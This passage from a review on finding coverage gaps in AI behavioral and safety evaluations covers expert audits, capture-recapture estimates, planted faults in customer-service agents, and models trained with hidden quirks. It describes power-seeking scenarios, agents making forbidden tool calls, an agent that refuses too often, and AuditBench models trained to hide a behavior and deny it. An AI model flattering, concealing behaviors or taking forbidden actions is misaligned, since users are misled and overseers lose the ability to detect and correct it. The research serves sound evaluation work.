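The students were slightly better than the models at sorting descriptions of behavior, but their lead was only one item out of 50, or two if their score was 84%, as a table in the paper reports. They matched only half of the extraversion items correctly. All five models beat them on the short descriptions. No model was best at both tasks, and the one that scored 97.5% on short descriptions scored only 72% on behavior.

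The models also had an advantage that they would lack in a gap audit, because new test items have no answer key. The program compared each item with the other items known to belong to each trait and chose the trait with the highest average similarity, so it used the published answer key for every item except the one it was sorting.

Scenarios for AI traits are more like descriptions of behavior, so people should at least check how a program sorts them. If the program misplaces 18 of 100 items, even one of them may hide a gap by landing in a cell that should be empty. A second person should therefore read any item that is alone in its cell.

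### A gap audit step by step

None of these studies is an expert gap audit of a model-written trait evaluation, and there may be no published example. The people who reviewed Petrova and Burden's generated scenarios, for instance, judged whether each one was realistic, difficult and relevant, which again concerns only scenarios that exist. An audit could adapt the steps from psychology as follows:

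1. Recruit people with different kinds of experience. For power-seeking, they might include a systems administrator, a fraud investigator, a researcher who has read many records of agents at work, and someone who uses agents in a language other than English.
2. Agree on what counts as power-seeking and what the test is for. Each auditor then lists situations alone, without seeing the items.
3. Merge the lists into one table, and keep a record of who proposed each situation.
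4. Shuffle the generated and human-written items together and remove any layout that reveals the source. Two people independently match each item to a situation.
5. Record which situations have no items and, separately, which have only a few. Do this for each set.
6. Have the whole panel rate how important it is to test each situation.

The auditors should list situations before they see the items because examples narrow people's thinking. Someone who has just read 30 chats in which a user offers the model influence will easily think of another such chat, but may not think of an agent that finds an unlocked account. It may help to give all the auditors the same few questions, such as who is present, what the model could gain, which tools it has and whether it has anything to hide. After the auditors finish their lists, the evaluator can add any gaps that a program has described.

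Hiding the source in step 4 prevents auditors from being stricter with items because a model wrote them. Some items will fit none of the listed situations, and the auditors then have to decide whether they overlooked a situation or the item falls outside the trait. The eight generated items in which a developer offers a chatbot money would raise this question if nobody had listed that situation.

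Lawshe's ratio is useful in step 6 if the panel applies it to situations instead of items. If six of seven auditors call a situation essential and the generated set has no items for it, the set has a clear gap. But the most valuable suggestions can also get low ratings. Perhaps only the systems administrator knows that agents sometimes retain valid passwords after a task ends. If none of the other six panelists considers this essential, its ratio is −0.71. The person who proposed a situation should therefore explain it before the vote, and the published results should include low-rated situations.

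After someone writes items for the gaps, the panel should review the set again. Another review takes experts' time, but generating the items costs very little. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a situational judgment test for one job cost $60,000 to $120,000 to develop in 2008, and they put the cost of generating 100 items with GPT models at no more than a dollar.

### Estimating how many gaps the auditors missed

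Auditors who work independently can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many gaps they all missed. Suppose one auditor finds 12 gaps and another finds 10, with six on both lists. Together they have found 16. The second auditor found six of the first auditor's 12, or half. If the second auditor finds half of all gaps, and found 10, there must be about 20 gaps in total, so both auditors missed about four. In general, if the auditors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ gaps and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

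*n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in the next catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people have inspected a document or program.

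El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested six versions of the method. They simulated two people inspecting a document with 30 faults, using 48 combinations of fault difficulty and inspector skill and 1,000 inspections for each. The best version for deciding whether a document needs another inspection was one by Chapman, which corrects for small numbers:

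(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

Chapman's formula also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common, whereas the simpler one would require dividing by zero.

When all the faults were easy to find, with each inspector having a 72% chance of finding any given one, the median error of the estimate was zero. The researchers then made 20 of the 30 faults hard, so that each inspector had only an 8% chance of finding any one of them. The median estimate fell to 14 faults. The two inspectors had found about 12 on average, so the estimate implied that they had nearly finished when about 18 faults remained.

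The estimate was too low because both inspectors found mostly the same easy faults, and the large overlap made their search look thorough. Gaps in a test probably also vary in how hard they are to notice. Many auditors would notice that no agent in the items can gain money, but few would think to look for leftover passwords. Auditors with the same background can also miss the same gaps. If another 20 gaps lie outside both auditors' experience, their lists don't change and the estimate stays at 20, even though the true total is 40.

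Recruiting people with different experience reduces this problem but can make the estimate too high. If a systems administrator and a fraud investigator each find gaps mainly in their own field, their lists might have only two gaps in common. The simple formula then gives an estimate of 60, even if few gaps remain.

The estimate also depends on which of the two auditors' descriptions are treated as the same gap. If the auditors list 12 and 10 gaps, counting eight as shared gives an estimate of 15, while counting four gives 30. Two people should therefore match the lists separately and see how much their estimates differ.

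Results from real documents also vary. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used faults that had arisen naturally in requirements documents from a student software project. The estimates tended to be too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped show which documents needed another inspection.

A gap audit can use the estimate in the same way. If the estimate is far above the number of gaps found, the evaluator has good reason to recruit another auditor. An estimate close to that number is weaker evidence that the search is complete, especially if the auditors have similar backgrounds.

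### When experts and benchmarks omit the same people

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, September 2026) argues that omissions from safety tests follow a pattern. Test builders start from a threat model, which specifies the harms, attacks and settings to cover. Gaikwad calls the difference between the population they had in mind and the population that will use the system a *threat-model coverage gap*. The builders of standard benchmarks mostly write in English and work in a few countries, so Gaikwad expects the harms they miss to be concentrated in other languages and countries. Automated attackers find more failures than people do within a given threat model, but a more thorough search does not add harms to that threat model.

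Gaikwad compares this with failures in other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it involved faulty implementation or human procedures. From 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device missed. Many of the experts in these cases were highly competent but were checking the wrong thing or the wrong group of people.

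Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A program translated 75 requests from English into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave no unsafe responses to the English requests but 35 to the 375 translated ones (9.3%).

This suggests an English test can miss failures, but the evidence is limited. A classifier labeled the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba responses it marked unsafe. The significance test treats the 375 translated requests as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages.

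The experiment also doesn't test Gaikwad's main claim, that people from other places are needed to find missing harms. All the harms came from the English benchmark, and a translation program exposed the failures without any local expertise. A study that Gaikwad cites gives better support. In that study, 155 African experts wrote the queries for a safety benchmark, and the results showed that English-centered benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if an automated attacker, starting from an English list of harms, found locally specific harms as often as local evaluators do. Nobody seems to have run that comparison.

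Reports of real incidents could reveal some of the missing harms. But Gaikwad points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to people whom those outlets rarely cover. Auditors who use these databases to think of situations will inherit this bias.

Gaikwad's argument is about harms rather than traits, but it also applies to audit panels. If everyone on a panel works at the same AI company, they may list similar situations and agree on which ones matter. The overlap estimate would then suggest they had found almost everything. Gaikwad recommends that benchmark developers state which languages, jurisdictions and settings their benchmarks cover and which they leave out. Auditors could do the same by publishing their backgrounds and the settings none of them know well, so that the next evaluator can recruit people who do.

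## Checking gaps against model behavior and planted faults

Text comparisons and expert audits can show that a test set leaves out a situation, but not whether a model would behave badly in it. If a model treats server access the same way whether or not somebody has offered it, tests for the empty bottom row of the power-seeking table would reveal nothing new. Researchers can check whether gaps matter by planting a known fault in a system and seeing which tests reveal it, a method that software engineers call mutation testing.

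### Seven faults in a customer-service agent

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven faults in an agent that handles airline bookings in τ²-bench, a published simulation of customer service. Each fault was one small change to the agent's setup:

- deleting the rule about cancellations within 24 hours
- reversing a condition in the policy, from "cannot" to "can"
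- removing the tool that cancels reservations
- renaming one parameter of a tool
- telling the agent to transfer every customer to a human
- cutting the policy to its first 40%
- cutting the agent's view of the conversation to the last four turns

The original agent and each faulty version then ran through two test suites. The first was τ²-bench's 50 hand-written airline tasks. For the second, a language model extracted 30 requirements from the policy and the tool descriptions. It then wrote 90 scenarios, three per requirement: an ordinary one, an edge case and one with a difficult but harmless customer.

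A suite counted as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and a 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. The generated suite detected one of the seven faults (the instruction to transfer every customer), and the hand-written suite detected none. But the generated suite had no scenario about the deleted cancellation rule, while 13 of the 50 hand-written tasks involved it.

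### Traced coverage and the ceiling

Yadav measured *traced coverage*, which is how many tests involve the part of the agent that a fault changes. A program counts these tests without running any conversations. It counts a generated scenario if the scenario was written for the changed requirement or its grading names the affected tool. It counts a hand-written task if the task's instructions or grading criteria involve the change.

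A fault can lower the pass rate only through tests that the agent used to pass. If the agent passed *b* of the affected tests before the fault, and the suite has *N* tests, those tests can lower the overall pass rate by at most

ceiling = *b* / *N*

Seven hand-written tasks involve the cancellation tool, for example, and the original agent passed three of them. Removing the tool can therefore lower the pass rate by at most 3/50, or 6 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. The table shows this fault and several others, including two from a smaller repeat with a retail agent. A negative drop means the pass rate rose.

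| Fault | Suite | Affected tests | Ceiling (points) | Overall drop (points) | Drop among affected tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rule deleted | Hand-written | 13 of 50 | 4 | −6 | −31 |
| Cancellation rule deleted | Generated | 0 of 90 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Cancellation tool removed | Hand-written | 7 of 50 | 6 | −4 | 43 |
| Cancellation tool removed | Generated | 12 of 90 | 9 | 8 | 67 |
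| Every customer transferred | Hand-written | 8 of 50 | 10 | −2 | −12 |
| Every customer transferred | Generated | 9 of 90 | 10 | 14 (detected) | 11 |
| Retail: exchange tool removed | Hand-written | 14 of 48 | 13 | −2 | 43 |
| Retail: every customer transferred | Hand-written | 0 of 48 | 0 | 17 (detected) | – |

The program could trace the effects of five of the seven airline faults to particular tests. For four of those, the ceiling was 10 points or less in both suites, so the affected tests alone could not have pushed the drop past the threshold.

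The ceiling also shows that counting affected tests can overstate coverage. The original agent passed only two of the 13 hand-written tasks about the cancellation rule, and a task the agent already fails can't reveal a new fault. Likewise, if a model already grabs power in a trait-test item, that item can't show that a later version has become worse.

Suppose a new version of a model starts taking power only when a developer offers an agent access to computers. Four of the 100 generated items in the power-seeking table cover this case, so the overall rate can rise by at most 4 points.

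### Why the average hid a broken tool

Removing the cancellation tool made the agent fail all seven hand-written tasks that needed it. The overall pass rate still rose, from 25 of 50 tasks to 27, because the agent passed five more of the other 43 tasks than before. The overall drop is a weighted average of the two groups:

(7/50) × (3/7) + (43/50) × (−5/43) = 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04

The five extra passes probably had little to do with the missing tool. Each version of the agent ran each task only once, and a language model's answers vary from run to run. In the retail repeat, the faulty agent also failed all six affected tasks that the original had passed, but it scored 21 out of 48 overall, compared with the original's 20.

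Scoring only the affected tests removes this noise. Scored this way, the drop was 43 points on the hand-written airline tasks and 67 on the generated scenarios, and both intervals excluded zero. But the size of the drop is unreliable. When Yadav reran the seven hand-written tasks three times each, the faulty agent passed none of the 21 attempts and the original passed only three, all on one task. That puts the drop at 14 points instead of 43. The original agent therefore passes about one of the seven tasks in a typical run, so the ceiling is closer to 2 points than 6.

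Scoring the affected tests did not reveal every fault. Reversing the policy condition caused no clear drop even on the tests that involved it. Deleting the cancellation rule seemed to improve the agent, which then passed six of the 13 affected tasks instead of two. Yadav attributes this to the original agent applying the rule too strictly and refusing too often. The clearest gap in the generated suite therefore did not cause it to miss a failure that the hand-written tasks caught.

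High coverage didn't guarantee detection either. Of the 90 generated scenarios, 51 involved the part of the policy that the shortened version left out, but the pass rate fell by only 2 points. It fell by 14 points on the hand-written tasks, although the interval just reached zero. The generated scenarios may have been too easy, since the original agent passed 88% of them, compared with 50% of the hand-written tasks. An agent could perhaps handle many of the generated scenarios without reading the omitted part.

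### A fault that reached tests outside its trace

Tracing can miss a fault's effect, as it did with the order to transfer every customer. None of the 48 hand-written retail tasks mentioned transfers, so the traced coverage and the ceiling were both zero. But the pass rate still fell by 17 points, because the order applied to every customer, whatever their request. On the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%.

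The ceiling limits only the effect that passes through the traced tests. It works for a missing tool, which matters only where the agent needs that tool, but not for a change in the agent's general habits. Many traits are more like habits than missing tools. For example, a model trained to be more eager for control might behave differently in situations nobody would have listed in advance. Yadav suggests also grouping tests by what the agent does in them, such as refusing, transferring or calling a particular tool, but has not tried this.

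The scoring method also mattered. On the generated airline scenarios, the transfer order lowered the pass rate by 22 points when a judge model read the conversations, but by only 7 when a program checked the final state of the bookings. If the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, an agent that transfers the customer and does nothing else passes the program's check. A power-seeking test would have the same weakness if it checked whether an agent finished its task but not what access it took along the way.

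Varied scenarios helped a little. The 30 ordinary scenarios detected none of the seven faults, while five of 20 random sets of 30, drawn from all three kinds of scenario, detected the transfer-order fault. The random sets also covered different requirements, so the kind of scenario may not be the only cause.

The study covers only two kinds of customer service, both from the same benchmark, and one example of each fault. The retail repeat covered only two faults, and after seeing the overall results, Yadav decided to score the affected tests separately. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the agent, the customer and the judge, so a failure it doesn't recognize could go unnoticed in all three roles. The detection count also depends on the threshold. The generated airline suite would have detected two faults at 5 points and none at 15. More runs would be an inexpensive improvement, since all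 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17.

### Planting more than a thousand faults

In a much larger experiment, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten systems in which several agents pass work to each other. A language model wrote one test for each agent, permitted tool, handover and forbidden tool. The researchers ran every test three times and counted a fault as caught only if at least two runs differed from the original. They then compared the full suite with three smaller selections from it.

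| Tests selected | All faults that changed how agents worked together | Faults that led to a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system close to the starting agent, like a developer's quick check | 72% | 56% |
| One or two basic tests for each agent | 56% | 50% |
| A random 10% | 49% | 40% |

The same model wrote all the tests, so style can't explain the differences between selections, but their different sizes might. The complete suite scored 100% by design, because the researchers counted only faults that at least one of its tests could reveal. None of the selections is a real human-written suite, so the study doesn't measure whether people or models leave larger gaps.

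It does show one kind of gap where faults are easy to miss. When the researchers removed a restriction on a tool, the three selections caught the change only 19% to 28% of the time. An agent seldom tries a forbidden tool unless a test steers it there, and ordinary tasks still work after the change. The empty bottom row of the power-seeking table is a similar gap.

### Rules distilled from a benchmark

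Planted faults show whether a suite notices a particular change. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, instead look for existing unsafe behavior that a benchmark would not have taught developers to prevent. Their method, SafeAudit, converts the benchmark into safety rules and checks whether an agent that has those rules still acts unsafely in new scenarios:

1. For each benchmark scenario, a language model writes a rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and should prevent the unsafe action.
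2. A program selects the rule that makes the agent safe in the most scenarios, then the rule that helps most with the remaining ones, and so on. A person removes redundant rules, which leaves between seven and 20 for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
3. Another model lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong in the same environment and turns them into 500 new scenarios.
4. The agent attempts the new scenarios with the rules in its instructions, which the program applies one after another. The program discards a scenario once a judge model labels the agent's actions safe.

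The *uncovered rate* is

scenarios still unsafe after every rule / all new scenarios

In one example, a user asks an agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the results to the contractor. The scenario would count as covered if the benchmark had led to a rule about confirming ambiguous recipients, because the agent should then ask first. This method treats two scenarios as alike if the same rule fixes both, regardless of how similar their embeddings are.

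Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks and reported that the benchmarks left more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The table gives the average uncovered rate over the four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

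The average across all 36 combinations of environment and agent is 31%, but individual results range from 5.6% to 78.0%. All 12 AgentHarm results are below 20%.

### What the uncovered rate depends on

The rate depends on the agent as well as on what the benchmark leaves out. In the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5. A scenario can remain unsafe because no rule applies to it or because the agent doesn't follow a rule that does. Llama's rates may be low because it was often too weak to carry out the unsafe action, since it completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks without the rules.

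A second analysis helps distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues had a model classify each remaining unsafe scenario by how and at what stage the error arose, and by which detail separated the right action from the wrong one. They then checked whether the benchmark already had a scenario of that kind. On ToolSafety, roughly 40% to 55% of the remaining scenarios were of a new kind. The rest had counterparts in the benchmark, so they are poor evidence of a gap.

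The researchers found that a vague rule such as "MUST verify all data" didn't work, so a benchmark can look incomplete just because a model summarized it badly. Applying the same rules in different random orders also changed the rate, with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points depending on the environment.

The judge adds further uncertainty because it was wrong 8.5% of the time in an earlier test. GPT-5's uncovered rates were between 6.6% and 13.4%, so wrong labels could account for much of them. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge for GPT-4o-mini lowered the uncovered rate for email from 56.4% to 45.8% and raised it for banking from 37.8% to 43.6%. Under both judges, SafeAudit still found more unsafe scenarios than a generator that asked a model for ways the agent could fail.

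The choice of generator may matter most. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, that simpler generator gave an uncovered rate of 31.8% for email, a little over half of SafeAudit's. SafeAudit instructs the model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block and to write requests implying that someone has already checked the details. The 500 scenarios were therefore selected to defeat rules, so the uncovered rate doesn't estimate how often an agent with those rules would fail in ordinary use.

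A generator also can't reveal a gap if it never produces a scenario that falls in it. As Chen and colleagues tested more scenarios, the uncovered rate rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as a gradual approach to broader coverage. The rate could also level off because the generator starts repeating itself. If a model helped write the benchmark and a similar model is used to find its gaps, both may omit the same situations, which would make the uncovered rate misleadingly low.

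SafeAudit uses generated scenarios to find gaps in existing benchmarks. Researchers could check a model-written evaluation the opposite way, by distilling rules from the generated set and testing the agent on human-written scenarios. If the agent still acts unsafely in a group of similar scenarios, and a person confirms that none of the rules applies to them, the generated set has probably missed something important.

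### Ten planted quirks

For behavioral traits, the nearest thing to a planted fault is a model that researchers deliberately made to misbehave. Gupta and colleagues used ten such models to test Bloom. Each was a Claude model with hidden instructions to show one quirk, such as flattering users, defending the dignity of inanimate objects or becoming more cheerful as a conversation continues. For each quirk, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the quirky model and 50 with the ordinary version, and a judge scored how strongly the quirk appeared.

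Bloom clearly separated the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks, even without example conversations. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the quirky one, which is a fault in the comparison rather than in Bloom's scenarios.

This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behavior described to it, but much weaker evidence of coverage, because the researchers used the same description to create the quirk and generate the scenarios. For example, if the quirk is described as a model becoming more cheerful over time, the scenario writer can use that description to plan a long conversation.

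Quirks that appear almost everywhere are also easy to find. A model that always flatters will do so in nearly any conversation, so even a narrow set of scenarios will detect it. Suppose a quirk appears only in one situation, which makes up a share *s* of the scenarios a generator writes. The chance that a suite of 50 independent scenarios includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − *s*)⁵⁰

The chance that the suite includes the situation at least once is 99.5% if *s* is 10%, 39% if it is 1% and 5% if it is 0.1%. If the generator never writes that situation, the chance is zero however large the suite is. Even including it once would raise the measured rate by only 2 points, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

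Anthropic had tested an earlier evaluation-writing agent on the same ten quirks. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that this agent distinguished quirky models from ordinary ones in 88% of runs and failed mainly on a few subtle or rare behaviors. A separate agent, which was not given descriptions of the quirks, found seven of the ten. Anthropic warns that behaviors researchers plant may not resemble those that arise by accident.

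Including the right scenario isn't always enough to reveal a behavior. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios and four models play the user in them. When GPT-5 played the user, the model with increasing cheerfulness scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points higher when the other three played the user. All four used the same scenarios, so a check of scenario coverage would have found no difference.

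### Behaviors limited to certain situations

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about rare situations. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, to deny the behavior when asked. Some behaviors appear in many responses, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without knowing its hidden behavior, then made ten guesses at what it was.

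The investigator identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which appear in everyday responses, but rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. The investigator had no reason to claim it worked at Anthropic, so the number of questions was probably not the main obstacle.

One tool solved this problem by having the tested model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users from Anthropic, which gave the investigator the missing clue, and the investigator then found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The clue came from traces of the model's training rather than a scenario writer's imagination, so the method usefully complements generated scenarios. It helped much less with models whose training made them better at concealment.

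The researchers also gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri produced from its 106 default scenarios, many of which offer a model the chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behavior. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the narrow range of the default scenarios. The summaries also distracted the investigator, which asked about a third as many questions of its own, so narrow coverage doesn't explain the whole drop.

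No published study appears to have used such models to compare a generated trait test with a human-written one. A direct test could work as follows:

1. One team chooses several situations and trains a separate model to show the trait in each one and nowhere else.
2. A second team, which knows the trait but not the situations, generates a test set.
3. The generated and human-written sets both run several times on the trained models and on the original.
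4. The first team compares how often each trained model shows the trait overall and among the items that match its situation.

Some of the situations should appear in both sets, because if neither set detects the trait in those situations, the training or the scoring has failed. The first team also has to check that the trait hasn't spread to other situations, as the transfer order did in the customer-service agent.

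People should choose at least some of the planted situations, because if a model chose them all and also wrote the test, both could leave out the same kinds of situation. *PROBE* (2026) compared software bugs found by coding agents with more than 2,400 that people had fixed. Bugs that appear only in a specific environment, such as a particular platform or software version, made up 10.8% of the human-fixed bugs but 4.7% of the agents' findings. Bugs that require someone to look at a screen or document, or to go through a series of actions, made up 3.8% of the human-fixed bugs and 0.7% of the agents' findings. These figures are shares of each group's bugs, so they don't show that the agents were unable to find such bugs.
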